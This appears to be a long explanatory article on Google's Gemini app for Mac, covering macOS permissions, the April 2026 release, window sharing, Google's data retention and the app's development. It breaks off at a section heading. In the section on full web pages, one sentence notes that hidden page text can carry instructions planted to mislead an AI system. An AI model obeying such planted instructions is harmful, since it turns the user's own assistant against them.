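# Google's Gemini app for Mac

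## What Gemini is and what a Mac lets an assistant do

Gemini is Google's name for both a family of AI models and the assistant that runs on them. Most people use the name to mean the assistant, a chat service in which a user types or speaks a request and gets back text, images or code. Google's *Use the Gemini app on Mac* lists uses such as drafting emails, summarising long documents, debugging code and answering questions about a picture. The models run on Google's servers, so the assistant needs an internet connection on any device.

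Mac users reached Gemini through a browser until April 2026, when Google released a desktop app for macOS. Google later extended the app to type into other apps, work on files and operate other software. What an assistant can do on a Mac depends a little on the kind of program it is, but much more on the permissions its user has granted.

### From browser tab to native app

In a browser tab, Gemini is a web page like any other. It receives what the user types, pastes or uploads, and must go through the browser for anything more, such as access to the camera or a view of the screen. It cannot on its own read a document open in another program or add text to it, and it cannot respond to a keyboard shortcut while the user is working elsewhere.

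Since macOS Sonoma 14, the "Add to Dock" command in Apple's Safari browser has let users save any web page as a web app, which has its own icon and opens the same website in its own window. According to Apple's *Use Safari web apps on Mac*, a web app shares no history, cookies or settings with Safari, and the user can set it to open automatically at login. If the user agrees, it can also access the camera, the microphone, the screen and the Mac's location. Apple's *Change Privacy settings for a web app on Mac* lists only these four items, so control of other apps is not included.

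Electron is a framework for building desktop apps from web code. An Electron app, such as Slack, bundles that code with a copy of Chromium (the browser engine behind Google Chrome) and a layer that lets the code read files and use operating system features. A native app doesn't need an embedded browser because its developers write it with the operating system's own tools, such as SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building interfaces.

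Mac enthusiasts generally loathe Electron apps, according to *Add to Dock* (Rosensteel, 2023), which also points out that a fully native interface can still be poor and that few companies have a financial reason to build one. The usual complaints are that Electron apps use too much memory, run slowly and have controls that feel out of place. An Electron app can still control a Mac as thoroughly as a native app with the same permissions, because macOS grants permissions to each app regardless of its toolkit.

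### How macOS guards other apps' content

Apple calls the permission system Transparency, Consent and Control. When an app first tries to use something like the microphone or information from another app, macOS shows the user a request with an explanation. The answer holds until the user changes it under Privacy & Security in System Settings. According to Apple's *App privacy access settings*, changing some settings requires an administrator's password, and an organisation that manages its employees' Macs remotely can turn off an app's access to the camera or microphone but cannot turn it on.

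Three of these permissions matter most for an assistant: screen recording, accessibility, and access to files and folders.

#### Screen Recording

The Screen Recording permission, called "Screen & System Audio Recording" in current versions of System Settings, lets an app capture what other apps display. The user grants it by clicking Allow in a dialog, as Apple's *Allow apps to use screen and audio recording* explains, or by turning on a switch next to the app's name in System Settings. Turning the switch off withdraws the permission. A user can also let an app record only sound. Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac* notes that any information a third-party app collects this way is covered by its developer's terms and privacy policy.

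Apple has twice reduced how often macOS Sequoia, released in 2024, asks users to reconfirm an app's permission to record the screen. Test versions asked every week. Apple then cut this to once a month, according to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024), and reduced it again in version 15.1, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024). People were also puzzled by the prompt's wording, which described the app as asking to "bypass the system private window picker".

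The picker, an alternative to full permission, is a macOS panel in which the user selects one window or screen to share. An app that relies on it receives only that selection, while an app with full permission can capture any window on display. If an app with full permission captures only the window its user chose, that limit comes from the app's design, and macOS does not enforce it.

#### Accessibility

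Apple built the accessibility features of macOS for people who cannot easily use a screen, keyboard or mouse. A screen reader has to find the text and buttons in every program to read them aloud, and voice control software has to press those buttons. The Accessibility permission gives other apps the same access. An app with this permission can read another program's interface as text and labelled controls, whereas a screen recording provides only a picture. It can also click and type in that program as the user would.

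When an app first tries to use these features, macOS shows an alert, but the user has to turn on a switch in System Settings to grant permission. Turning the switch off withdraws it. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns users to grant this permission only to apps they know and trust, because it also gives those apps access to contacts, calendars and other information.

Many apps need only a small part of this power. Grammarly, which corrects people's writing as they type, cannot work on a Mac without the permission. Maccy, a small program that keeps a history of copied text, needs it only to simulate the keystroke for "paste". macOS offers no other way to do that, according to Maccy's developer, whose remarks appear in *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026), a Mac developer's running collection of reactions to Apple's latest changes. So users who know that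 an app has the permission still know very little about what the app does with it.

Those changes have also made the setting harder to find. In macOS 27, which Apple released on 14 September 2026 according to 9to5Mac's *macOS 27 Golden Gate*, it is called "Device Control and Data Access". According to Apple's description in version 27.2, which Hackett (2026) reproduces in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, an app with this access can send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any app.

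On 16 November 2026 Apple released a test version of macOS 27.3 that splits the setting in two. "Accessibility" is again a category for assistive technology. Other apps that control the Mac come under a new heading, "System & App Protection Override", where the user can choose which apps a program may control. Hackett's post gives the example of allowing Mail but not Messages. The user can still remove all the limits. According to Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*, the program can then see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke. The test version also adds an option to have an app ask each time, and a menu bar indicator that lights up while one app controls another. Permissions granted earlier stay in force.

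Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, attributed the split to concern about agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. Developers' reception of the split was mixed at best. One developer whom Tsai quotes counted nine clicks to grant the permission and called parts of the warning false. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, objected to the indicator because several of his everyday utilities keep it lit all the time, so he expects to overlook it when it matters. His criticism seems fair, because a warning that is always on carries no information, and an assistant that works across apps all day would keep it on.

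Apple has also given individual users more control on company Macs. Companies used to be able to silently grant Accessibility access to their own security software, but in macOS 27 the employee can switch that access off. When developers objected in *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer replied, "We really want the user to be in control here."

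Apple's *Allow apps to control other apps on Mac* describes a related permission, Automation, which lets one app use another's features without the user opening the second app. The first app does this through commands that the second app's developers provide for scripts. Apple requires consent for both kinds of control because an app that cannot open the user's stored email could otherwise get at it by controlling Mail.

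#### Files and folders

Since macOS 10.15, an app has needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, the Desktop, iCloud Drive or a network drive, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The user gives consent in a dialog for the specific folder, such as the one in Apple's *Allow apps to use your Documents folder*. The user can later turn each app's access to each location on or off under Files & Folders, as Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* explains. The protection depends more on where a file is stored than on the file itself. Apple notes, for example, that a photo library loses its protection from other apps if the user moves it out of its usual location.

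Full Disk Access, the broad version, opens every file on the Mac, including the data of Mail, Messages and Safari and the contents of backups. The user has to turn it on in System Settings. In October 2026 Apple announced that it would make this harder to do, and gave the growing capability of AI agents as a reason (Moren, 2026, *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*). *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the change in the November test version, where the default button now leads to a choice of particular folders. To grant full access, a user must click a red OK button for each type of data at risk, then confirm, then enter a password.

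Tsai found that an app still has no way to tell macOS which folders it needs, so its developers have to explain this to users in their own instructions. Tsai also found that there is no read-only option. This second gap is the serious one for an AI assistant, because a user who wants it to summarise the contents of a folder cannot let it read the documents without also letting it overwrite or delete them.

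### Login items and background helpers

Permissions control what an app can access while it is running. The settings for whether it runs are on a separate page in System Settings, under General > Login Items & Extensions.

A login item is an app that opens automatically when the user starts up the Mac or logs in. To remove one, the user selects it in the "Open at Login" list and clicks the minus button. Apple's *Remove login items to resolve startup problems on your Mac* recommends doing this as a test when a Mac has problems starting up. Holding down Shift while logging in skips the whole list once.

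Less visible are background helpers, small separate programs that do part of an app's work and can run while the main app is closed. Many apps use them. Apple's *Change Login Items & Extensions settings on Mac* lists checking for updates and syncing data as typical jobs. The helpers appear on the same page under "App Background Activity", but the user can only switch them on or off. *Manage Login and Background items* (hoakley, 2025) reports that some turn themselves back on after a user disables them, and that many have names nobody could identify.

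Before macOS 13, helpers were difficult to remove. Apps placed them and their settings files in folders shared by the whole system, where they remained after the user deleted the app. Deleting only the settings files didn't help, because the app put them back the next time it opened. Since macOS 13, developers can keep helpers inside the app itself, so deleting the app removes them too, and macOS clears its own records, normally the following night. In *How Ventura is changing Login and Background Items*, hoakley (2023) expected many apps to keep using the older method for some time. From macOS 26, if an app's background tasks stay active after the user quits it, macOS prompts the user to choose whether to allow this, according to Apple's *Manage login items and background tasks on Mac*.

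A login item makes an app run from the moment the user logs in. It gives the app no new access to anyone's data, but the app may already have access, which helps explain the dispute over Gemini's login item.

### Four levels of reach

An assistant on a Mac can do four broadly different things with other people's software, and each rests on some of the permissions above.

| Level | What the assistant does | Permission it usually needs |
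|---|---|---|
| Reading a window | Takes in what another app displays | Screen Recording |
| Inserting text | Puts words or images where the user is working | Accessibility |
| Changing files | Creates, edits, moves or deletes documents on the disk | Files & Folders or Full Disk Access |
| Operating apps | Clicks, types and moves through other programs | Accessibility, often with Screen Recording |

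The order roughly follows how serious a mistake would be. If the assistant misreads a window, the user gets a wrong answer. If it writes bad text, the text appears at the cursor, where the user can see and delete it. A bad change to a file may go unnoticed until somebody next opens the file. An assistant that operates apps can mistakenly send an email or place an order, which no undo command will reverse.

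The permissions do not match this order exactly. Accessibility covers both inserting text and operating apps, so when a user grants it for dictation, macOS also lets the app press buttons in other programs. The choice of apps in macOS 27.3 limits where that can happen, but a program with access to Mail can still send a message as well as draft one. Whether it stops at the draft depends on how its developers built it and when they require the user's approval.

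## The first release, 15 April 2026

Google's first Gemini app for the Mac could read a window the user chose to share, but it could not change anything in other programs. News reports a month earlier had led people to expect it to do more.

### The March reports

On 19 March 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Google Begins Testing Gemini Mac App to Match ChatGPT and Claude* that Google had started a private test of a Gemini app for the Mac with members of the public, who could give feedback and help find bugs before a wider release. Google told them that this early version had "only critical features from the other clients", meaning the existing versions of Gemini.

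The app was code-named "Janus", and an app researcher known as M1Astra had shared copies with Bloomberg, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Tests New Gemini for Mac App with ‘Janus’ Code Name* (2026). It looked much like Gemini on the iPhone and iPad. MacRumors' *Google Working on Native Gemini AI App for Mac* (2026) adds that it could search the web, analyse uploaded documents and save past conversations. Google asked the testers to try making images, tables, charts, video and music, and to comment on how it handled maths questions.

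The new part was "Desktop Intelligence", a feature described in the app's code. A user would turn it on for particular apps. Gemini could then "see what you see" and "pull content directly from these apps", but only while Gemini was in use. iPhone in Canada gave the calendar as an example. Pulling entries directly from the calendar could let Gemini answer a question about next month even when the window showed only one week.

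Reporters disagreed about what else the feature would do. MacRumors expected it to let Gemini complete tasks. Engadget's *Google is reportedly testing a Gemini app for Mac* said it was unclear whether Gemini could act inside the apps it could see, and Android Authority's *The Gemini app for macOS is secretly in beta testing* (2026) warned that the feature might not reach the final release. All three were interpreting the same short passage from an unfinished program, so this caution was sensible.

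### What Google released

Google released the app on Wednesday 15 April, less than a month after Bloomberg's report. Michael Friedman, a group product manager at Google, announced it in a blog post, *The Gemini app is now on Mac*. Thurrott's *Google Brings Gemini App to the Mac* quotes him describing the app as "always just a keyboard shortcut away". Until then, Google had made Gemini apps only for Android and iOS, as Li notes in *Google launches native Gemini app for Mac*.

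The first public version was 1.45.6.217. iDrop News' *Google’s Gemini App Hits the Mac* attributed the version number to the weeks of private testing, and found the app a bit less ambitious than Bloomberg had predicted. It included most of what testers had tried but lacked most of Desktop Intelligence.

| Ability in the March reports | In the April release |
|---|---|
| Searching the web, analysing uploaded documents, recalling past chats | Yes |
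| Making images, video and music | Yes |
| Seeing what is on the screen | Yes, in a window the user shares |
| Taking content directly from other apps, such as the calendar | Only full web pages in a browser, with the Accessibility permission |
| Completing tasks in other apps | No |

Android Authority's *Google’s latest Gemini move puts it right on Apple’s desktop* reported that Google's wording had become tamer since the "Desktop Intelligence" passage. Some coverage still used that name, including AppleInsider, an Apple news site, which applied it to window sharing. This makes the release sound closer to the March reports than it was.

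### Opening the app

Pressing Option+Space opens the mini chat, a small bar labelled "Ask Gemini" that floats over whatever is on the screen. It expands to show the answer. If the user closes it, pressing the shortcut again within ten minutes brings the conversation back. iDrop News found that the user can extend this limit to 30 minutes or have the app clear the chat immediately.

Option+Shift+Space opens the full window. According to Google's *Gemini app, now on macOS*, the user can change both shortcuts in the app's settings, and can also open the app from the Dock or the menu bar. The full window looks the same as the Gemini website, with a side panel for earlier chats. MacStories' *Google Releases Gemini for Mac* describes a search field there and a "My Stuff" section, which holds images and videos the user has made.

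ChatGPT's Mac app already used Option+Space by default, as the blogger VibecodedThis pointed out in *Google Gemini Now Has a Native Mac App*. Anyone with both apps has a reason to change one of the shortcuts. A reader commenting on Tsai's *Gemini App for Mac* (2026), a collection of reactions to the release, suspected that Google wanted to capture the habits of ChatGPT users. But Google may have chosen the shortcut simply because it is an obvious one for a box that appears over other work. Apple's own search tool, Spotlight, opens with Command+Space, and the search program that Google released for Windows a day earlier opens with Alt+Space, the PC equivalent of Option+Space.

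### Tools and models

A plus button at the left of the mini chat opens a menu called "Add files and tools". Its upper part is for giving Gemini material to work with:

- files from the Mac
- documents in Google Drive, the company's online storage service
- pictures in Google Photos
- collections in NotebookLM, a Google research tool that answers questions about sources the user has gathered
- an open window, through "Share window"

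According to iDrop News, window sharing was the only item in this menu that the website's version lacked. The user grants macOS permission and picks a window. Gemini can then use what the window shows, but it cannot click or type in it.

The app could work with local files, as several launch reports said, in the narrow sense that the user could upload a file or share a window in which it was open. Google's launch material did not describe Gemini searching folders or saving changes to a document. The technology site Geeky Gadgets, summarising Paul Lipsky's video about the app, listed working directly with files on the Mac among the things users still wanted.

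The lower part of the menu has options for specific tasks. "Create image" uses Google's Nano Banana model, "Create video" used its Veo model at launch, and "Create music" produces audio. A submenu holds four more tools. Canvas is a workspace for editing a document or code beside the chat, and Deep Research looks through many web pages and writes a report on them. Guided Learning teaches a subject step by step, and Personal Intelligence lets Gemini draw on the user's data in other Google services.

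Controls at the right of the bar turn on voice input, open the full window and change the model. At launch, the model settings were Fast, Thinking and Pro. Fast and Thinking both ran on Gemini 3, but Thinking spent longer on a question before answering. Pro ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The website offered the same settings. Since the models run on Google's servers for both the app and the website, a user who asked the same question with the same material had no reason to expect a better answer from the app.

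### Syncing and missing features

The app syncs chat history and memory (what Gemini retains about the user between conversations) across all devices on the same Google account. MacStories saw its old chats appear as soon as it installed the app. Geeky Gadgets lists syncing between platforms as a feature still to come, but MacStories' experience and Google's page contradict this.

Users could not always continue a synced chat in the Mac app. In June 2026 Zac Hall, whom Tsai quotes, reported that in at least one conversation the app replaced the text box with a button that opened the website. The same conversation worked normally in a Safari web app.

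The clearest omission was Gems, versions of Gemini that users customise for particular jobs, such as editing or coding. iDrop News found that users still needed a browser, iPhone or iPad to use them. Geeky Gadgets reports that the app also lacked Notebooks, for organising saved work, and some of the website's Canvas editing functions.

Frequent Gemini users who switched to the app gained a shortcut and window sharing but lost some tools. Opinions varied. MacStories called the app "a cut above" the Safari web app it had been using. A commenter on Tsai's page, who had installed the Gemini app on a work computer, found it fine but not very different from the website. The commenter saw little use for the mini chat and was thinking of going back to Safari.

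### What "free" meant

Google offered the app free to people aged 13 and over, in every country and language in which it offers Gemini. The app required macOS 15 and Apple silicon, the processors that Apple has put in its Macs since late 2020, so it did not run on Intel Macs, even those that can run macOS 15. Google's product page listed both requirements, but its notice to business customers gave only macOS 15, as reports at the time often did.

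The app also requires 8 GB of memory and 200 MB of free disk space, according to Google's help page. Every Mac with Apple silicon meets the memory requirement. Google's product page as of December 2026, *Download Gemini for desktop*, specifies "Apple Silicon MacBooks", which would leave out desktop models such as the iMac. The help page specifies only "a Mac" and is probably more reliable.

Users download the app from Google's website and drag it into the Applications folder. In March, a MacRumors reader had asked Google to use Apple's Mac App Store instead, so that the app would be "properly sandboxed". macOS limits which files and system features a sandboxed program can reach. Apple requires sandboxing for everything in the Mac App Store but not for programs downloaded elsewhere, though these still need the usual macOS permissions.

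The app has no price of its own, and its limits are those of the user's Gemini plan. People without a subscription can use Gemini only up to a certain amount. MacRumors' *Google Launches Native Gemini AI App for Mac* gives the monthly prices of the three consumer subscriptions at launch:

| Plan | Monthly price, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google AI Plus | $7.99 |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 |
| Google AI Ultra | $249.99 |

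These subscriptions raise the limits on Gemini everywhere, including the website and phones, so nobody had to pay extra to use it on a Mac. The December product page for the desktop app, however, restricts "selected features" to subscribers aged 18 or over, a condition that was not on the page at launch.

### Work and school accounts

The release also covered Google Workspace, Google's suite of email, documents and other tools for organisations. *Now available* (2026), Google's launch-day notice to Workspace customers, lists all business and education customers as eligible, along with subscribers to the individual version of Workspace.

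The Mac app was on by default for any organisation that already had Gemini enabled. Employees and students still had to download it, but they could then sign in with a work or school account and use it without an administrator's approval.

Administrators control access to the app through the Generative AI settings in Workspace's Admin console, the website where they manage their organisation's accounts. These settings existed before the Mac app, and the notice mentions no separate switch for it. An administrator who wanted to let staff use Gemini in a browser but not share windows with it would presumably have had to block the app or its permissions on the Macs themselves.

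### The Windows program of 14 April

Engadget's *Google unleashes a native Gemini app for the Mac* incorrectly reported that Google had released a Gemini app for Windows the day before. The program that came out on 14 April was the "Google app for desktop", a search tool.

Mahagaokar, who manages products for Search, introduced the Google app for Windows in *The Google app for desktop is now available for Windows users* (2026) as a way to bring Google Search to the desktop. Alt+Space opens a box that searches the web, Google Drive, and the computer's files and installed programs. The user can also select something on the screen to search for or translate, or share a window or the entire screen and ask questions about it.

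The Gemini app for Mac and the Google app for Windows are easy to confuse because both open with nearly the same keyboard shortcut and answer questions about a shared window. The Windows app includes AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, which runs on Gemini models. Two such releases in two days were also unusual for Google. According to Li (2026), in *‘Google app for desktop’ launches on Windows*, the company rarely makes desktop programs for consumers and prefers to rely on the browser. That article treated the two projects as separate, noting that the Gemini team was working on a Mac app. Google did not release a Gemini app for Windows until September 2026, about a week before Li (2026) mentioned it in *Gemini app for macOS adding send and read iMessage integration*.

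### Google's promise

Friedman wrote in the post that the April version laid the foundation for a "personal, proactive and powerful" desktop assistant, and that Google would have more news in the coming months. Cult of Mac's *Gemini Mac app puts Google AI right in your workflow* linked this to the March reports of closer integration with other apps.

The first release was somewhat "personal", since it carried over the user's history and memory. It was hardly proactive, because the user had to open it and ask a question. AppleInsider tried the app and judged it more of a quick-access tool than a fully integrated assistant. Using it mostly meant typing, pasting and uploading, as with any other chatbot.

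AppleInsider also saw Apple's control over Mac permissions as an obstacle that Google could not remove by itself. Apple decides which permissions exist and how hard they are to grant, so it can limit outside assistants while giving its own deeper access. Apple's changes in the autumn partly supported this view, since they made broad access harder to grant but did not forbid it.

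## How the app sees the screen and where the data goes

When Google announced the Mac app to its Workspace customers, it gave the example of a user sharing a window that shows a chart and asking, "What are the three biggest takeaways here?" To answer, Gemini needs a picture of that window, which Google may keep for three days or for years, depending on the user's account and settings.

### Sharing a chart, step by step

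If the chart is in a spreadsheet, the user presses Option+Space, clicks "Add files and tools" in the mini chat, selects "Share window" and chooses the spreadsheet. The first time, macOS asks for permission. Google does not name the permission in its instructions for this step, but it is almost certainly Screen Recording. An app that uses Apple's one-window picker doesn't need that permission, but the Gemini app's later keyboard shortcut captures a window without showing a picker.

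The user then types and sends the question. The app captures the window as it looks at that moment and uploads the image to Google with the question. iDrop News describes this as essentially sharing a screenshot. If the window shows a document that has never left the Mac, Google receives a picture of it. MacHow2, a Mac advice site, recommends the feature because there are "no screenshots or uploads required", which is true only of what the user has to do.

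Along with the picture and the question, Google collects technical details about the device and the app, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. It also always collects some location data, by default a general area based on the user's IP address or the home and work addresses in their Google Account.

Gemini replies with text in the mini chat and leaves the spreadsheet unchanged. It has only the picture, so it can read the chart's title and labels but not cells scrolled out of view. If the bars aren't labeled with figures, it has to estimate their values from their height. Google warns that Gemini can present inaccurate information as fact, so users should check the three takeaways against the data before quoting them.

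### How much Gemini can see

The window stays attached to the chat after the first answer. iDrop News found that Gemini can capture it again as the conversation continues, until the user clicks the "x" beside the window's name at the bottom of the text area. This helps someone who corrects the chart and wants a second opinion, but it can also send things the user never meant to share. If the chart is in a browser tab and the user switches to their email in the same window, Gemini could send Google a picture of the inbox with the next question.

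The user can share any window with Gemini, but each capture covers only that window, not the whole screen. The headline of Neowin's *Google's new Gemini desktop app can see everything on your Mac screen* is therefore misleading. Before the release, iDrop News' *Google Plans to Bring Gemini ‘Desktop Intelligence’ to Your Mac* reassured readers that macOS would not let the app snoop on them without their permission. That protection is strongest before the user clicks Allow; afterward, the user relies on Google to capture only the chosen window.

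Gemini normally gets only the visible part of a web page. To let it read full pages, the user has to turn on the Accessibility permission for Gemini in System Settings. By July 2026, Google's *Gemini for macOS* also listed this permission as the way to give Gemini access to "all files saved in a shared local folder". Google does not explain there why folder access depends on Accessibility, when macOS normally controls it under Files & Folders.

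A full page can contain much that the user has not looked at, such as the comments under an article or earlier messages in a long email thread. Google warns users of Gemini in Chrome, its browser version, that it may use page content they cannot see. The same is probably true of full pages in the Mac app. Hidden text can also include instructions planted to mislead an AI system, though these are less dangerous while the assistant can only read.

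The Accessibility permission isn't worth granting just for help with long articles, because it also lets the app read and operate other programs, and scrolling down and asking again works about as well. The permission stays in force when Google adds new abilities to the app. 9to5Google reported that planned agent features would rely on screen access and Accessibility to let Gemini see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard. A user who had granted both permissions for reading would already have given the app the access those features need.

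### The two Command keys

In early June 2026, Google announced a faster way to share a window. Pressing both Command keys at once attaches the active window to the chat (Li, 2026, *Gemini app for macOS gets new icon and hotkey screenshot shortcut*). Li compared the shortcut to the Gemini overlay on Android, a panel that opens over other apps on a phone. By July, Google's product page listed the shortcut as the way to share a window, although its help page still describes the menu. Users can change the keys in the app's settings.

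Google advertises the shortcut as a way to pull "whatever is on your screen" into the chat. In an answer to a question further down the same page, Google says more narrowly that Gemini uses what is visible in the front window. The second description matches Li's report.

The user picks one of the open windows from the menu, but the shortcut attaches whichever window is active, which may not be the one the user is looking at. For example, someone with a chart on one display and Messages on another might reply to a friend, look back at the chart and press both Command keys without clicking on the chart first. That would attach the friend's messages instead. Pressing the keys by accident is less of a danger, since ordinary shortcuts use only one Command key.

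The chat shows the name of the attached window, so the user can still catch the mistake and click the "x" to remove it. Google does not say whether the app uploads the picture when the user attaches the window or only when they send the question. Removing the window keeps it out of later questions, but the first picture may already be on Google's servers.

### What Google keeps

The privacy notice, which Google last updated on 13 October 2026, applies to personal accounts. It comes with a longer set of questions and answers, the Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, updated on 26 October. The notice covers "screens you ask about", which almost certainly includes a shared window, though neither document mentions "Share window" by name.

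How Google handles a user's data depends mainly on a setting called Keep activity. When it is on, Google saves the user's chats, along with any files and screens they share, and uses them to improve its services and train its AI models. When it is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours. Google treats temporary chats similarly, even when Keep activity is on.

| Account or setting | How long Google keeps a chat | Training of Google's models | Human review |
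|---|---|---|---|
| Keep activity on | 18 months by default; up to three years for reviewed chats | Yes | To improve Gemini and to protect users, Google and the public |
| Keep activity off | 72 hours | Only if the user sends feedback | To protect users, Google and the public |
| Temporary chat | 72 hours | No | To protect users, Google and the public |
| Work or school account | 18 months by default; the administrator decides | Not without permission | Not without permission |

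When Keep activity is on, users can change the 18-month retention period to three months, 36 months or no limit, and can delete chats at any time. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to choose ads and will tell users if this changes.

#### Human review

Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a portion of the chats. They judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside company.

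Removing the account details protects a typed question better than a screenshot. A question about a chart may not identify the person who asked it, but a picture of an inbox still shows names and addresses. Because Google no longer connects the reviewed copy to an account, it does not delete that copy when the user deletes their activity, and the copy can remain for up to three years.

#### Limits of the privacy settings

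Turning off the Keep activity setting prevents most of this, but Google may still have people look at chats to protect its users, itself and the public. Google also says Gemini's settings do not stop it from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services.

Even if a user has Keep activity off, when they send Google feedback about a bad answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats and the content in them. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google can keep it for up to three years. If the user complains about the chart, Google could therefore keep the chart itself and anything else they shared in those 24 hours.

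Turning the setting off disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, including the user's email and online documents, and prevents it from carrying out tasks that need Google's remote browser or remote computer. For an occasional sensitive window, a temporary chat is better because the user loses nothing in other conversations. It also keeps the content out of Gemini's memory, which can otherwise use sensitive details from earlier chats to personalise answers. According to Li's account of the June update, the Mac app has a button for temporary chats in the top-right corner.

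#### Live screen sharing

A window attached to an ordinary chat most likely falls under the Keep activity setting, along with uploads and other screens, so Google can train on it while that setting is on. Google says that it does not use "Gemini Live videos and screenshares" to improve its services by default, but that statement is about Gemini Live, a separate mode for spoken conversation in which people can also share video or their screen. Gemini Live has its own setting.

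#### Files

Google treats files that a user uploads to a chat like shared screens. However, if a user adds files to a notebook as sources, Google does not use them directly to train its generative models, though it may use chats about them.

The notice also covers folders users connect to the Mac app so that Gemini can work on the files inside. To complete a task, Gemini may pass information from those folders, including details the user considers sensitive, to other services, which handle it under their own privacy policies. Disconnecting an app such as Google Drive does not delete the data Gemini has already saved from it, so users have to delete that data separately.

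### Where Google's terms leave out the Mac

Google was slow to add the Mac app to its privacy terms. On 19 May 2026, more than a month after the release, the terms in its Privacy Hub still covered "only" a list of products that included the website, the phone apps and Gemini in cars, but not the Mac app. Google had added it by 15 July. The omission was probably an oversight, since Google had no obvious reason to handle a chat from a Mac differently from one on its website. But early users who checked could not confirm which rules applied to a feature that captured their screens.

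Google added a heading for the Mac in August. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, the only question under it concerned the app's voice mode. Google answered that it saves transcripts according to the Keep activity setting and does not store the audio, but did not say how long it keeps the picture of the active window that the voice mode also captures.

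Google is clearer about similar features on other devices. When Gemini operates apps on an Android phone, it takes screenshots, and Google says that trained reviewers look at them and that it uses them to improve its services if Keep activity is on. Mac users have to infer from the general word "screens" that the same rule applies to window sharing.

Google says that Gemini in Chrome logs the content of web pages to the user's account only temporarily and leaves it out of their saved activity. It makes no such statement about pages that the Mac app reads with the Accessibility permission, so Google could keep the same article for longer if the user shares it through the Mac app. For users who care about the difference, it is safer to assume that Google does keep it longer.

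### Work and school accounts

People who sign in with a work or school account get stronger protection from Google. In its Workspace privacy terms of 6 October 2026, Google promises that without permission it will not train its generative models on their chats and uploaded files or let human reviewers read them. The organisation's administrator decides whether to save conversations and can have them deleted after 3, 18 or 36 months. If the administrator turns off conversation history, Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours. When these users send feedback from the Gemini app, Google receives only their rating of the answer, and it does not train its generative models on feedback.

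These terms list the Gemini website, the phone apps and Gemini in Chrome, but not the Mac app. They very likely apply to it anyway, because Google introduces the list with "including", so the list may not be complete. Google's April notice also placed the Mac app under the same administrator controls as the rest of Gemini.

The Workspace terms protect an organisation's data from outsiders, but the organisation's own administrators can use audit logs to track how employees use the Gemini app.

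Window sharing also weakens some of the protections organisations place on their files. If an administrator stops users from downloading, printing or copying a document in Google Drive, Gemini will not retrieve it for them. Organisations can also encrypt files so that Google cannot read them. But if an employee with permission to read such a document opens it, the Mac app could capture the window and send Gemini a picture of the page without retrieving the file from Drive.

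### Messages, passwords and work documents

Google asks people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. This is reasonable advice for typed questions, but a capture includes everything in the window, even things the user has stopped noticing. To follow the advice, the user has to check the whole window before each question.

Other people's messages are the hardest to protect, because every safeguard depends on the person using the Mac. That person grants the macOS permission and uses the "Share window" menu, while the friend or colleague who wrote the message has no say. Google tells users to upload only content that they have the rights and permissions to, but leaves that judgement to them. It also notes that some privacy laws, including the European Union's, may let people object to the use of their personal data, but the friend or colleague would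 first have to find out that the capture existed.

Most programs display passwords as dots, so a screenshot usually doesn't reveal them. The danger comes from secrets that are visible on the screen, such as recovery codes in a note or access keys in a programmer's code. Keys in code are a realistic example because Google promotes window sharing for debugging. None of Google's settings solves this problem. Google keeps even a temporary chat on its servers for 72 hours, and deleting a saved chat does not remove a copy that somebody has already reviewed. A user who has shared a working password or key should replace it.

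If an employee signs in to the Mac app with a personal Google Account and shares a window showing a confidential company report, Google's consumer terms apply. If Keep activity is on, Google may train on the image and reviewers may see it, even if the company pays for Workspace and has chosen its strictest settings. Signing in with the work account avoids this, but the employer cannot enforce that choice through its Workspace settings, which govern only the accounts it manages.

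## How the app was built and how it behaves on a Mac

Google executives presented the Mac app as an example of how fast a small team can build software with AI tools. Outside developers then found a lot of translated Java code inside it, and users found a background helper that came back after they removed it.

### Google's account

Josh Woodward, who leads the Gemini app and Google Labs, wrote on X that a small team had built "100+ features in less than 100 days" in response to users' feedback. He called the app "100% native Swift" and "lightning fast". Swift is the programming language Apple introduced in 2014 for apps on its devices.

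Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the team built the first release with Antigravity, the company's tool for writing software with AI agents. The developer describes what a program should do, and the agents write the code, run it and correct their mistakes. In his post, which The Tech Outlook's *Google introduces the Gemini app on Mac* reproduces, Pichai wrote that the team went "from an idea to a native Swift app prototype in a few days".

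The "few days" cover only the prototype, an early version that shows whether an idea works. For a chat app, that can be little more than a text box connected to Google's servers. The finished app took much longer. 94040's *Gemini For Mac Doesn't Seem Like A Big Deal* estimated the project's start date from Woodward's figure, which puts it no earlier than the first week of January 2026. Members of the public were testing the app by 19 March, so the team had at most about ten weeks to reach that stage and almost four more before the release.

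Neither executive said how much of the code Antigravity's agents wrote. "Built with Antigravity" could mean that they wrote nearly all of it, or that engineers used the tool for some of the work. Woodward did not list the 100 features either. Many of the obvious ones, such as image generation and Deep Research, already ran on Google's servers, so the team had to give them buttons and a place to show results. Even so, three months is quick for a company that rarely makes desktop programs.

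The description of the app as "lightning fast" came without any measurements. A native interface can open and respond quickly, but it does not shorten the wait for an answer from Google's servers.

Pichai also had a product to promote, since Google offers Antigravity to outside developers. Antigravity was a separate program for Mac, Windows and Linux until 13 October 2026, when Google built it into the Gemini Mac app during the rollout of its Gemini 4 Argon model (Li, 2026, *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*). Google now advertises that users can open it from the app in one click to write code and try out ideas.

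### Java inside a Mac app

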